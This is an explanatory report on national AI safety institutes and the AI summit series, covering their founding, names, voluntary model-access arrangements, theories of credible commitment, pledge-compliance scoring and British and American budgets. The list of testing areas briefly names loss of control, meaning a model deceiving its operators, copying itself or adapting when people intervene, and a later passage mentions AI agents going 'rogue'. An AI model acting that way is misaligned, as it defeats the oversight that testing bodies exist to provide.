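# Government commitment to AI safety institutes and participation in international AI summits

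## What AI safety institutes are and how the AI summits began

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within a week of each other in autumn 2023, around the time of a meeting of governments at Bletchley Park in England. That meeting was the first in a series of AI summits. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and another is scheduled for Geneva in June 2027. About a dozen governments now have an institute or something close to one, though these differ a good deal in size and powers. The UK and US institutes have both since been renamed.

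AI safety institutes focus mainly on frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary now. Other models can be close behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two openly downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Specialized models can be dangerous even if they lack general capability. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of genome language models, which could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and argues that an institute concerned with national security should cover such models too.

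### The first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, published in October 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as a "first wave". All three are technical government institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI systems and leave the rest of AI policy to other parts of government. None is a regulator, so they cannot fine a company, force it to hand over a model or forbid a release.

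Testing is central to the work of AI safety institutes. The IAPS researchers sorted the work around it into research, standards and cooperation. The standards category ranges from voluntary test procedures in Japan and the United States to European Union rules that feed into regulation.

The EU's AI Office does not fit the description of an AI safety institute well. The European Commission created it with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, in mind, and later gave it the duties of a safety institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 study from the Centre for Future Generations, concluded that the office is not an AI safety institute, because it was the only body examined that had regulatory powers and its scope was the broadest. Other governments still treat it as the EU's institute.

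### What an institute does in a year

The work begins with getting access to a model, ideally early enough for pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests the model before its developer releases it. Early access requires the developer's cooperation. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone can download and run the models without such an arrangement. The US body assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, and posted a notice of the result on its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

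Next come the tests. The British government set out what it wanted to examine in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from what was then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the list still serves as a fair guide to the field:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or large-scale disinformation. The question is how far a model lowers the barriers for a person who already wants to do harm. Specialists call the extra help "uplift".
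- Societal impacts, among them psychological harm, biased outputs and effects on democracy. Some of these show up only after release, in usage data and incident reports.
- Safeguards. Testers attack the protections around a model, by hand or with automated tools, to learn what it takes to break them.
- Loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

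When a model performs poorly on a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. The 2023 paper listed this underestimation among the problems the institute should research. Testers respond with capability elicitation, which means adjusting their method until the model performs as well as they can make it perform. Some doubt always remains, which helps to explain why the British government decided at the outset that its institute would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one.

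After testing a system, an institute reports first to developers and officials, and the public usually sees less. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding certain details. Test material on biological weapons could help an attacker. Published test questions can also end up in the training data for later models, and the test then measures very little. Practice also changes over time. Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the US body had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems and that Congress had been asking why since August.

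Institutes also publish their methods so other testers can use them and compare results. The institutes' international network finished its first guidance document for outside evaluators in the summer of 2026. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the US body's request for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift.

### Bletchley, November 2023

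Britain already had a small team working on AI safety, the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up in the spring of 2023. On October 26, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that an AI Safety Institute would succeed it. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on November 1, and on its second day the technology secretary published the new institute's functions and scope. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the change to a House of Lords committee chair as a move to "a more permanent structure". The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the search for public-sector uses of AI stayed with the department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

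Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced at the summit on November 1 that her government would launch its own institute to evaluate frontier models, and committed it to a formal partnership with the British institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. She told the academics and executives in the audience that she would call on them to join a consortium. The Commerce Department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

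From its first week, the institute also had diplomatic work to do for the summit's participants, alongside its laboratory work. Governments at Bletchley agreed that test results should go to other countries where a model would be used, as far as security allowed, and the British paper made sharing them one of the institute's tasks. They also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the writing, and assigned the institute to house his secretariat.

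At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments adopted a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) cited the statement as its foundation when it launched in San Francisco six months later. Germany also endorsed the statement but did not decide to create its own institute until June 2026, more than two years later.

| Place | Date | Host | Official name and theme |
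|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 1–2, 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul | May 21–22, 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | AI Seoul Summit: safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris | February 10–11, 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi | February 16–20, 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit |
| Geneva | June 21–22, 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

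The summit's title has not included "safety" since the first meeting, though the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI as one of the Swiss organizers' two priorities. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

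### Names, dates and parent ministries

The British body, the "UK institute" for short, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich, keeping the initials AISI (Security Informed, 2025). In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Months later the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the old department.

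The American body, or "US center", has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as NIST (2025) confirmed, left it within NIST. The latest change followed a September 2026 order by President Trump that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so "SI" in official American documents means AI of any kind. Researchers have long reserved the term for a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at every task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted some confusion. By October 12 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White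 House* of that date.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched on November 21, 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They met in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on December 9.

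The institutes' founding dates don't all mark the same kind of event. Some governments, including the UK and US, created a new body, while Singapore and the EU gave the role to one they already had or were already planning. Japan's date is the month its first head took office, and the dates for Canada and France come from Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The table covers Germany and every network member except Kenya.

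| Government | Founded | Parent ministry or agency | Present name |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | AI Security Institute |
| United States | Announced November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Japan AI Safety Institute |
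| Singapore | 2024, out of a center opened in 2022 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| European Union | May 2024 | European Commission | European AI Office |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Korea AI Safety Institute |
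| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Germany | Decided June 2026, announced August 2026 | Not settled; the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency supply the first staff | German AI Safety and Security Institute |

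The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so a document from 2025 or 2026 that uses those letters may concern either country.

### Access by consent

In most of these countries, institutes test unreleased models by agreement with the developers. The British paper of 2023 put information-sharing "on a voluntary basis", and ministers still say the UK institute's early access depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. The US center also lists making voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had completed a framework for testing advanced models, which is also voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not released the text, the testing metrics or a date for companies to start using the framework. The EU is the exception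 because its AI Office can enforce a law on the developers it examines.

Germany's plans illustrate the case for separating testing from enforcement. Its institute is to have no regulatory role, but for now it draws on two agencies with enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues worry that a developer will hesitate to share confidential details of a model if the Federal Network Agency could use those details to ask the European Commission to act against the company. They propose giving the two agencies only general findings about risk and nothing that identifies a developer.

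Developers can also withhold consent for reasons that have little to do with the institute. In September 2026 the UK institute disclosed in a letter that the American developer Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he was confident about the models the institute then had, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence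 of any outcome".

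## What counts as a commitment

A government commits itself when it does something now that will make backing out difficult or embarrassing later. To back out, it might have to break a contract, get parliament to repeal a law, or face embarrassment in front of allies. How firmly a minister speaks doesn't affect whether the government is committed, and much of what governments do at AI summits doesn't meet this definition.

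A statement of intent describes what a government plans, and the government loses little if the plan lapses. Germany took two years to decide on an institute after endorsing the Seoul Statement of Intent, and faced no visible consequences for the delay. An announcement is a stronger commitment only if something hard to undo follows it. The White House has not published its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what commitments the government would break by changing course. Attending a summit is weaker still, because it does not oblige a government to do anything afterward.

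### Why a promise needs a cost

In the 1950s, when the United States was promising to fight for distant allies and needed its adversaries to believe it, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state becomes more credible by tying its own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. The usual illustration is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that the enemy can see it has no retreat.

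The EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to an irreversible commitment in AI policy, because it legally requires the European Commission to supervise developers and the Commission cannot repeal it alone. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has already faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers.

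Schelling's states had to convince their enemies, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have similar trouble convincing its own citizens, even if its goals never change and everybody shares them. Suppose it would be best for nobody to live on a certain flood plain, and the government says it will never build levees there. People can see that once there are houses on the plain, protecting them will make sense. So they build houses, and the army's engineers then build levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. The prospect of a patent gives people a reason to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it.

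Kydland and Prescott set this out in a two-period model. A government choosing its second-period policy takes people's first-period choices as given, so it ignores that those choices depended partly on what people expected the policy to be. Choosing the best policy at each moment gives the best overall result only if those expectations did not affect people's choices, or if the choices did not affect the outcome. Kydland and Prescott did not attribute the problem to short-sightedness, since a later government can weigh the whole future carefully and still have no reason to honor an expectation that people have already acted on.

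An AI safety institute faces the patent problem when it asks a developer for early access. The government promises to use the details only for testing, but if they later point to a breach of the law, the government of the day may think it right to use them, and developers can foresee that. Pralle and colleagues propose passing only general findings to Germany's enforcement agencies, which is a rule in Kydland and Prescott's sense because it removes the government's later choice.

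In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways leaders make their intentions believable. Leaders tie their hands by creating consequences they will face later if they don't follow through, such as the anger of a public that heard the promise. They sink costs by spending resources up front that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilizing troops.

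Computers bought for an institute are a sunk cost. The purchase is good evidence that a government wanted the work done at the time, but a later minister can give the machines to another program and lose nothing. Switzerland's public offer to host the 2027 summit makes it harder to back out, because cancelling would embarrass it in front of every government it had invited. Many acts do some of both, such as hiring a hundred specialists, which costs money now and makes closing the institute awkward later. Past spending therefore counts as a commitment only to the extent that undoing it would hurt the government, though it remains useful evidence of priorities.

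Signing an international text could in principle create a commitment or send a costly signal, which Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, names as two of the main ways international institutions might influence states. A summit declaration does little of either, because a government gives up almost nothing by signing and no body penalizes a signatory that then does nothing. Fearon's angry public may not exist here either, because voters who would punish a leader for backing down in a military crisis are unlikely to notice a cut to a testing laboratory.

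### Five measures

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation (2026)* cautions against treating statutes, strategies, guidance, mandates and budgets as interchangeable. A strategy can allocate resources without giving anyone an enforceable right, and voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law yet carry no penalty. It recommends looking at a country's whole portfolio, because a reader who looks only at the best-known document can miss both strengths and gaps. For AI safety institutes and summits, five measures cover most of that portfolio.

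| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Money | What a government gave up to pay for the work, and for how long it has promised to keep paying | What the money bought, or whether the next budget will continue it |
| People | Whether a body can do technical work at all | Whether anyone acts on the results |
| Mandate and law | What a body may or must do, and how hard it would be to take the task away | Whether it has the staff and funds to do it |
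| Independence | Whether it could publish a finding that ministers or companies dislike | Whether it has findings worth publishing |
| International participation | What a government will say and do in front of other governments | What it does at home |

Counting mandates can overstate how far governments have committed themselves, because few mandates may be enforceable. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules on general-purpose AI as of July 30, 2026 in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of those areas. However, only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.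 Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

Independence is the measure closest to Schelling's idea. A minister who gives up the power to edit an institute's findings limits her own future choices, and she may do so without spending anything.

International participation is the easiest measure to observe and to overrate. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares countries' AI frameworks, counts an international framework only if it is binding at the national level. This rule is meant to avoid crediting a country for promises that never turned into protection for people who live there. Under it, none of the AI summit declarations would count. The rule seems too strict for a study of summits, where hosting a meeting or lending staff to a joint test takes real effort, but it is reasonable for signatures.

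### Two cases where the measures disagree

In February 2025 Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union as having accepted it. A British government spokesperson complained of too little "practical clarity on global governance" (Taipei Times, 2025). At the time, Britain was funding the largest of the AI safety institutes. It scores high on money and people, but lower on mandate and law because its institute could test unreleased models only with the developers' agreement. Its score on independence is limited because the institute was part of a government department. Its record on international participation is mixed, since it refused the Paris declaration but had hosted the first summit and belonged to the network of institutes. Judging by the Paris signatures alone would have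 placed Britain behind dozens of governments that had no institute.

The United States did roughly the reverse a year later. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 while the money Congress appropriated for its center stayed flat. The endorsement raises its score only on international participation. The declaration contained only voluntary, non-binding initiatives, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests the endorsement might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP it showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda.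 On either reading, the government could abandon the declaration with very few consequences.

A government's signatures and spending can conflict, partly because different people control them. In the United States the executive endorses a declaration and Congress votes the money. Even where one government controls both, as in Britain, whether it wants the testing done is a separate question from whether it can accept a particular text. The number of signatures also depends heavily on wording, since a text that asks for little can attract governments that agree on little. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that the American and British refusals in Paris do not sort countries into "two simple camps".

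### Whether governments kept their AI summit pledges

No published audit appears to score governments on the pledges they made at the AI summits. Existing audits focus on companies. At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the Paris summit, and a civil society project, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, checked after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

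*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based only on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may protect their weights without disclosing how, since they have reasons to keep their defenses secret. The paper recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify.

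The way governments run the summits helps explain why nobody has done the same for them. Each host supplies its own secretariat, and no one is responsible for following up on the previous host's promises. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposed a permanent secretariat that would carry work forward between summits and check on the companies. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reviewed the series a year later and found that the secretariat was still ad hoc and the agenda still depended on the host. At the Paris summit, for example, the French program left out any follow-up from the companies that had made the Seoul promises, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* from RUSI, a British defense think tank.

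*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written shortly before Paris, takes a more favorable view. It credits the regular meetings with turning early discussions into firm commitments, because each summit set a deadline for the next. The company results partly support this. Ten of the sixteen companies had done at least some of what they promised by the deadline, but the commitments were still well short of firm.

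Outsiders can roughly check whether governments kept their commitments when they promised a definite product. Before the Paris summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* listed three initiatives that needed progress updates: the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes. Governments were responsible for the last two and delivered both. The network was already running, and Bengio's team published the report in January 2025 and a new edition before the New Delhi summit. Other pledges are much harder to check. At Bletchley, governments agreed to share test results, but this sharing leaves little public trace, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is doing it.

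### How researchers score G7 and G20 pledges

Researchers have tracked compliance with G7 and G20 commitments for much longer. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published annual compliance reports since 1996. The latest, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers compliance up to June 1, 2026, with 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in June 2025. Volunteer analysts searched public documents and news reports, then gave each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure or contrary action. The group converts the averages to percentages, so a score of 0 becomes 50 percent. The overall average was +0.61, or 80 percent.

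Pledges about AI score well under this method. The two on the 2025 list, on helping smaller companies adopt AI and on using AI in energy systems, scored 88 percent each. Kirton, who works with the group, put average compliance on earlier AI pledges at 92 percent, against 78 percent for G7 pledges on all subjects. He concluded that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits. His evidence is thin, because the 92 percent comes from four assessed pledges, out of 57 that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024.

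The wording of a pledge also affects its score. At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, G20 leaders promised to promote international cooperation and further discussions on the international governance of AI. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks, including China, Russia and the United States. Under its guidelines, "verbal reference affirmation" could count as compliance, and promoting something did not require a new initiative. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, held nine days into the scoring period. Australia's included attending the Bletchley summit and signing the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A government could therefore meet a pledge to promote discussion of AI governance by attending a summit and signing another declaration.

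More specific pledges tend to get lower compliance scores. The G20 Research Group assessed a 2021 pledge to implement the G20's AI principles while considering the needs of small businesses and start-ups. The average score was 73 percent, with ten members complying fully, nine complying partly, and South Africa failing to comply. On the 2025 G7 list, the lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, which is specific because a government either helps to produce the document or does not. Promises to support biodiversity and quality infrastructure scored 100 percent. The pledges also differ in subject, so these comparisons only suggest that specificity lowers scores.

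The method can detect a change in government policy. The G7 Research Group found that American compliance with the 2024 pledges fell from 95 percent in its interim report to 75 percent in its final report, over a period that included the change of president in January 2025.

Scoring a pledge's ambition as well as compliance with it partly addresses the problem of vague pledges. Juricevic's *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, an old student paper from Toronto, examined Canadian and American promises on debt and trade from 1996 to 1999 and scored each promise's ambition out of five, partly by asking whether it would change the status quo. Under this method, the 2023 G20 pledge on AI would keep its perfect compliance score but get a low one for ambition.

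## Money: budgets and how secure they are

Budgets are easier to check than summit pledges because governments publish much of what they plan to spend. But the headline figure doesn't show how many years the money has to last or who can take it back, and for AI safety institutes both vary widely between countries.

Institutes receive five main forms of support. One is an annual appropriation, which a legislature votes for a single year. The money stops unless the legislature renews it, so a program can end without anyone deciding to end it. Another is a multi-year settlement, in which the finance ministry fixes a department's budget several years ahead and the money continues unless somebody acts to stop it.

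Governments also make one-off awards, often to launch a new body. A later minister can't take back money the body has already spent, but the award doesn't entitle it to funding the next year. With an internal loan, one part of government advances money to another, which later repays some or all of it from its own budget. Partner contributions come from outside government, usually as free use of a company's models or computers. They cost taxpayers nothing, but the company can decide not to renew them.

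### Britain's four sums

The British government has announced money for its institute four times, and people often confuse the figures. The Centre for Future Generations puts the initial investment at over £100 million and separately records a promise to hold yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. A table in the same study combines the two as £100 million with "funding secured until 2030", which reads as if the £100 million had to last until then. The £100 million was start-up money, and the study gives no date by which the institute had to spend it.

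In October 2025, DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department, published its research budgets up to the financial year 2029/30. It listed £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a total of £306 million. The £240 million quoted in press reports covers only the last four years, and began to arrive in April 2026. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, mistakenly stated in September 2026 that the institute "got" the £240 million in 2025, and gave its annual budget as about £66 million.

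| Sum | Years it covers | Relation to the other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Over £100 million | From 2023, with no end date given | Start-up money that came before the yearly plans |
| £66 million | 2025/26 | Not part of the £240 million |
| £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year | Starts where the £66 million ends |
| £120 million | Announced in October 2026, with no years given | On top of the £240 million |

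The 2025 plan cut the institute's budget by 9 percent, from £66 million to £60 million, and then kept it flat. If inflation runs at 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the budget of ARIA, an agency that funds speculative research, from £220 million to £400 million a year. According to a footnote, the institute's money was to "maintain current operations", so ministers had decided to keep the institute but not expand it.

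HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and their capital budgets until 2029/30. Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 because it let research bodies plan ahead. However, DSIT called its figures "a guide" and kept the freedom to move money between years, reallocate what programs do not spend, and cut back investments that do not deliver. A minister could therefore take money from the institute without changing the department's total. The settlement protects the institute mainly because someone would have to decide to cut its funding, whereas an annual budget can run out without such a decision.

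In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, increased the institute's funding well beyond the plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, after a series of security incidents involving AI models. The announcement gives no period for the money, although it does for smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for a new institute on the economics of AI. If the institute spent the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it spent everything in one year, its budget would triple and then fall back to £60 million.

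The institute's £120 million was 29 percent of the Budget's AI security package. techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from the British technology industry's trade association, puts the package at more than £415 million and itemizes the rest:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
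- £60 million for the first phase of a National Cyber Shield

The techUK breakdown leaves out the £40 million that, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the Budget also put into a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go "rogue", which sounds close to the institute's own work. So most of the new security money went to defending against AI-enabled attacks and outbreaks of disease, and a smaller share to finding out what the models can do.

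Trade associations tend to welcome Budgets, and techUK had asked for more money for the institute in its submission. But techUK described the funds for AI security and cyber defense as new and those for quantum technology as repackaged.

### Authorization and appropriation in the United States

A federal program in the United States normally depends on two laws. An authorization sets up the program and permits Congress to spend up to a certain sum on it, often for several years. Only an appropriation provides the money, usually for one fiscal year (October to September). Congress can also fund work that has no authorization of its own, as it has done for the US center from the start.

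FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* describes the 2026 provision as "up to $10 million" out of $55 million for AI research at NIST, so NIST could legally have spent less on the center. The same deal gave NIST's programs some protection by barring agencies from cutting more than 5 percent of a program's staff or funding, or relocating its employees, without congressional approval.

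The center's other funding is a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their technology. In July 2024 the fund awarded $13.8 million to two departments, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). MeriTalk reports that the safety institute's share was $10 million. The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists the award as fully paid out and 20 percent repaid.

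How much of the loan the center will keep depends on the repayment terms. From February 2024 the fund required agencies to repay at least half of any new award, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If that rule applied here, the center, or NIST on its behalf, will keep at most $5 million. The fund is also an unreliable source of future money. Congress took back $100 million from it in fiscal 2024, and both chambers' proposals for fiscal 2027 would add only $5 million for the whole federal government.

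### The $20 million ceiling

H.R. 9363, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the center its first authorization, at $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. If it passes, appropriators will have to provide the money each year and could provide less.

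Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is far too little. He told a hearing in July that the sum "truly needed" would be "closer to $100 million a year". At the committee meeting in June he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", partly because the experts it needs can earn more elsewhere.

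The bill stayed at $20 million even though its Republican sponsor, a senior Democrat and the White House all favored more money. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites two people familiar with the talks who blamed a procedural rule. The rule stops a House bier from allocating an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. This reverses the textbook order, in which the committees that write authorizations set the limit within which appropriators work.

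Transformer's sources said the larger amendments were never formally introduced, which differs slightly from Roll Call's account but is compatible with it in substance. The science committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", which is consistent with a higher figure causing trouble for the bill. Obernolte has also included $100 million in a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which he wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. They had not introduced it when Transformer described it in mid-2026.

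### Fiscal 2027

The administration has asked Congress for more money for the center than H.R. 9363 would authorize. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Its starting figure is $1 million above the $10 million maximum that Congress had set. The same request would cut NIST as a whole from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects added by individual members of Congress. Asking for that increase while cutting the agency by more than a quarter is fairly strong evidence that the administration valued the center.

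However, Congress sets the budget, and it had not done so by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the relevant bill on a party-line vote, as *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reported. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration had requested, so a larger budget for the center would mean deeper cuts to other laboratory work. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, found in late November that the full House had passed only three of the year's twelve spending bills and the Senate had passed none.

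For now, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's funding until December 11. Without a new law, federal agencies would face their third funding lapse of 2026, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026), but another stopgap is more likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in a resolution lasting until March 31, 2027. The exceptions Akin describes are mostly for the military and NASA. Under such a resolution, the center would be funded at about its 2026 level for half of fiscal 2027, and a new Congress under Democratic control would decide its funding for the other half.

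### Nine times as much, or six

Comparisons of the British and American budgets vary more than they should. Mint's column compared £66 million a year with $10 million. Transformer wrote that the UK institute has "almost six times the funding" of the US center.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the new £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the British £66 million is about $89 million, or 8.9 times the $10 million appropriation. Transformer put the center's funding for the year at about $15 million because it added half of the $10 million loan, which makes the British figure 5.9 times as large.

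The choice of British year makes a smaller difference. US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlapped both the year when the UK institute had £66 million and the year when it had £60 million. Using £60 million lowers the ratio of the British budget to the US center's to about 8 without the loan and 5.4 with it. The loan belongs in an estimate of what the center could do that year, but not in an estimate of what Congress has committed, because Congress did not vote it for the center and at least some of it must be returned.

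### Other governments

Few other governments have given comparable figures, and most of those available date from 2024, when the institutes were new.

| Government | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, from the 2024 federal budget, or about C$10 million a year |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | A new institute, announced in November 2025 |
| Singapore | S$50 million | A 2022 grant to set up the center that later took on the institute's role |
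| European Union | €46.5 million | Setting up the AI Office, with money from existing budgets |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | |
| France | Unclear in 2024 | |
| South Korea | No 2024 figure | The Centre for Future Generations left it out for lack of detail |

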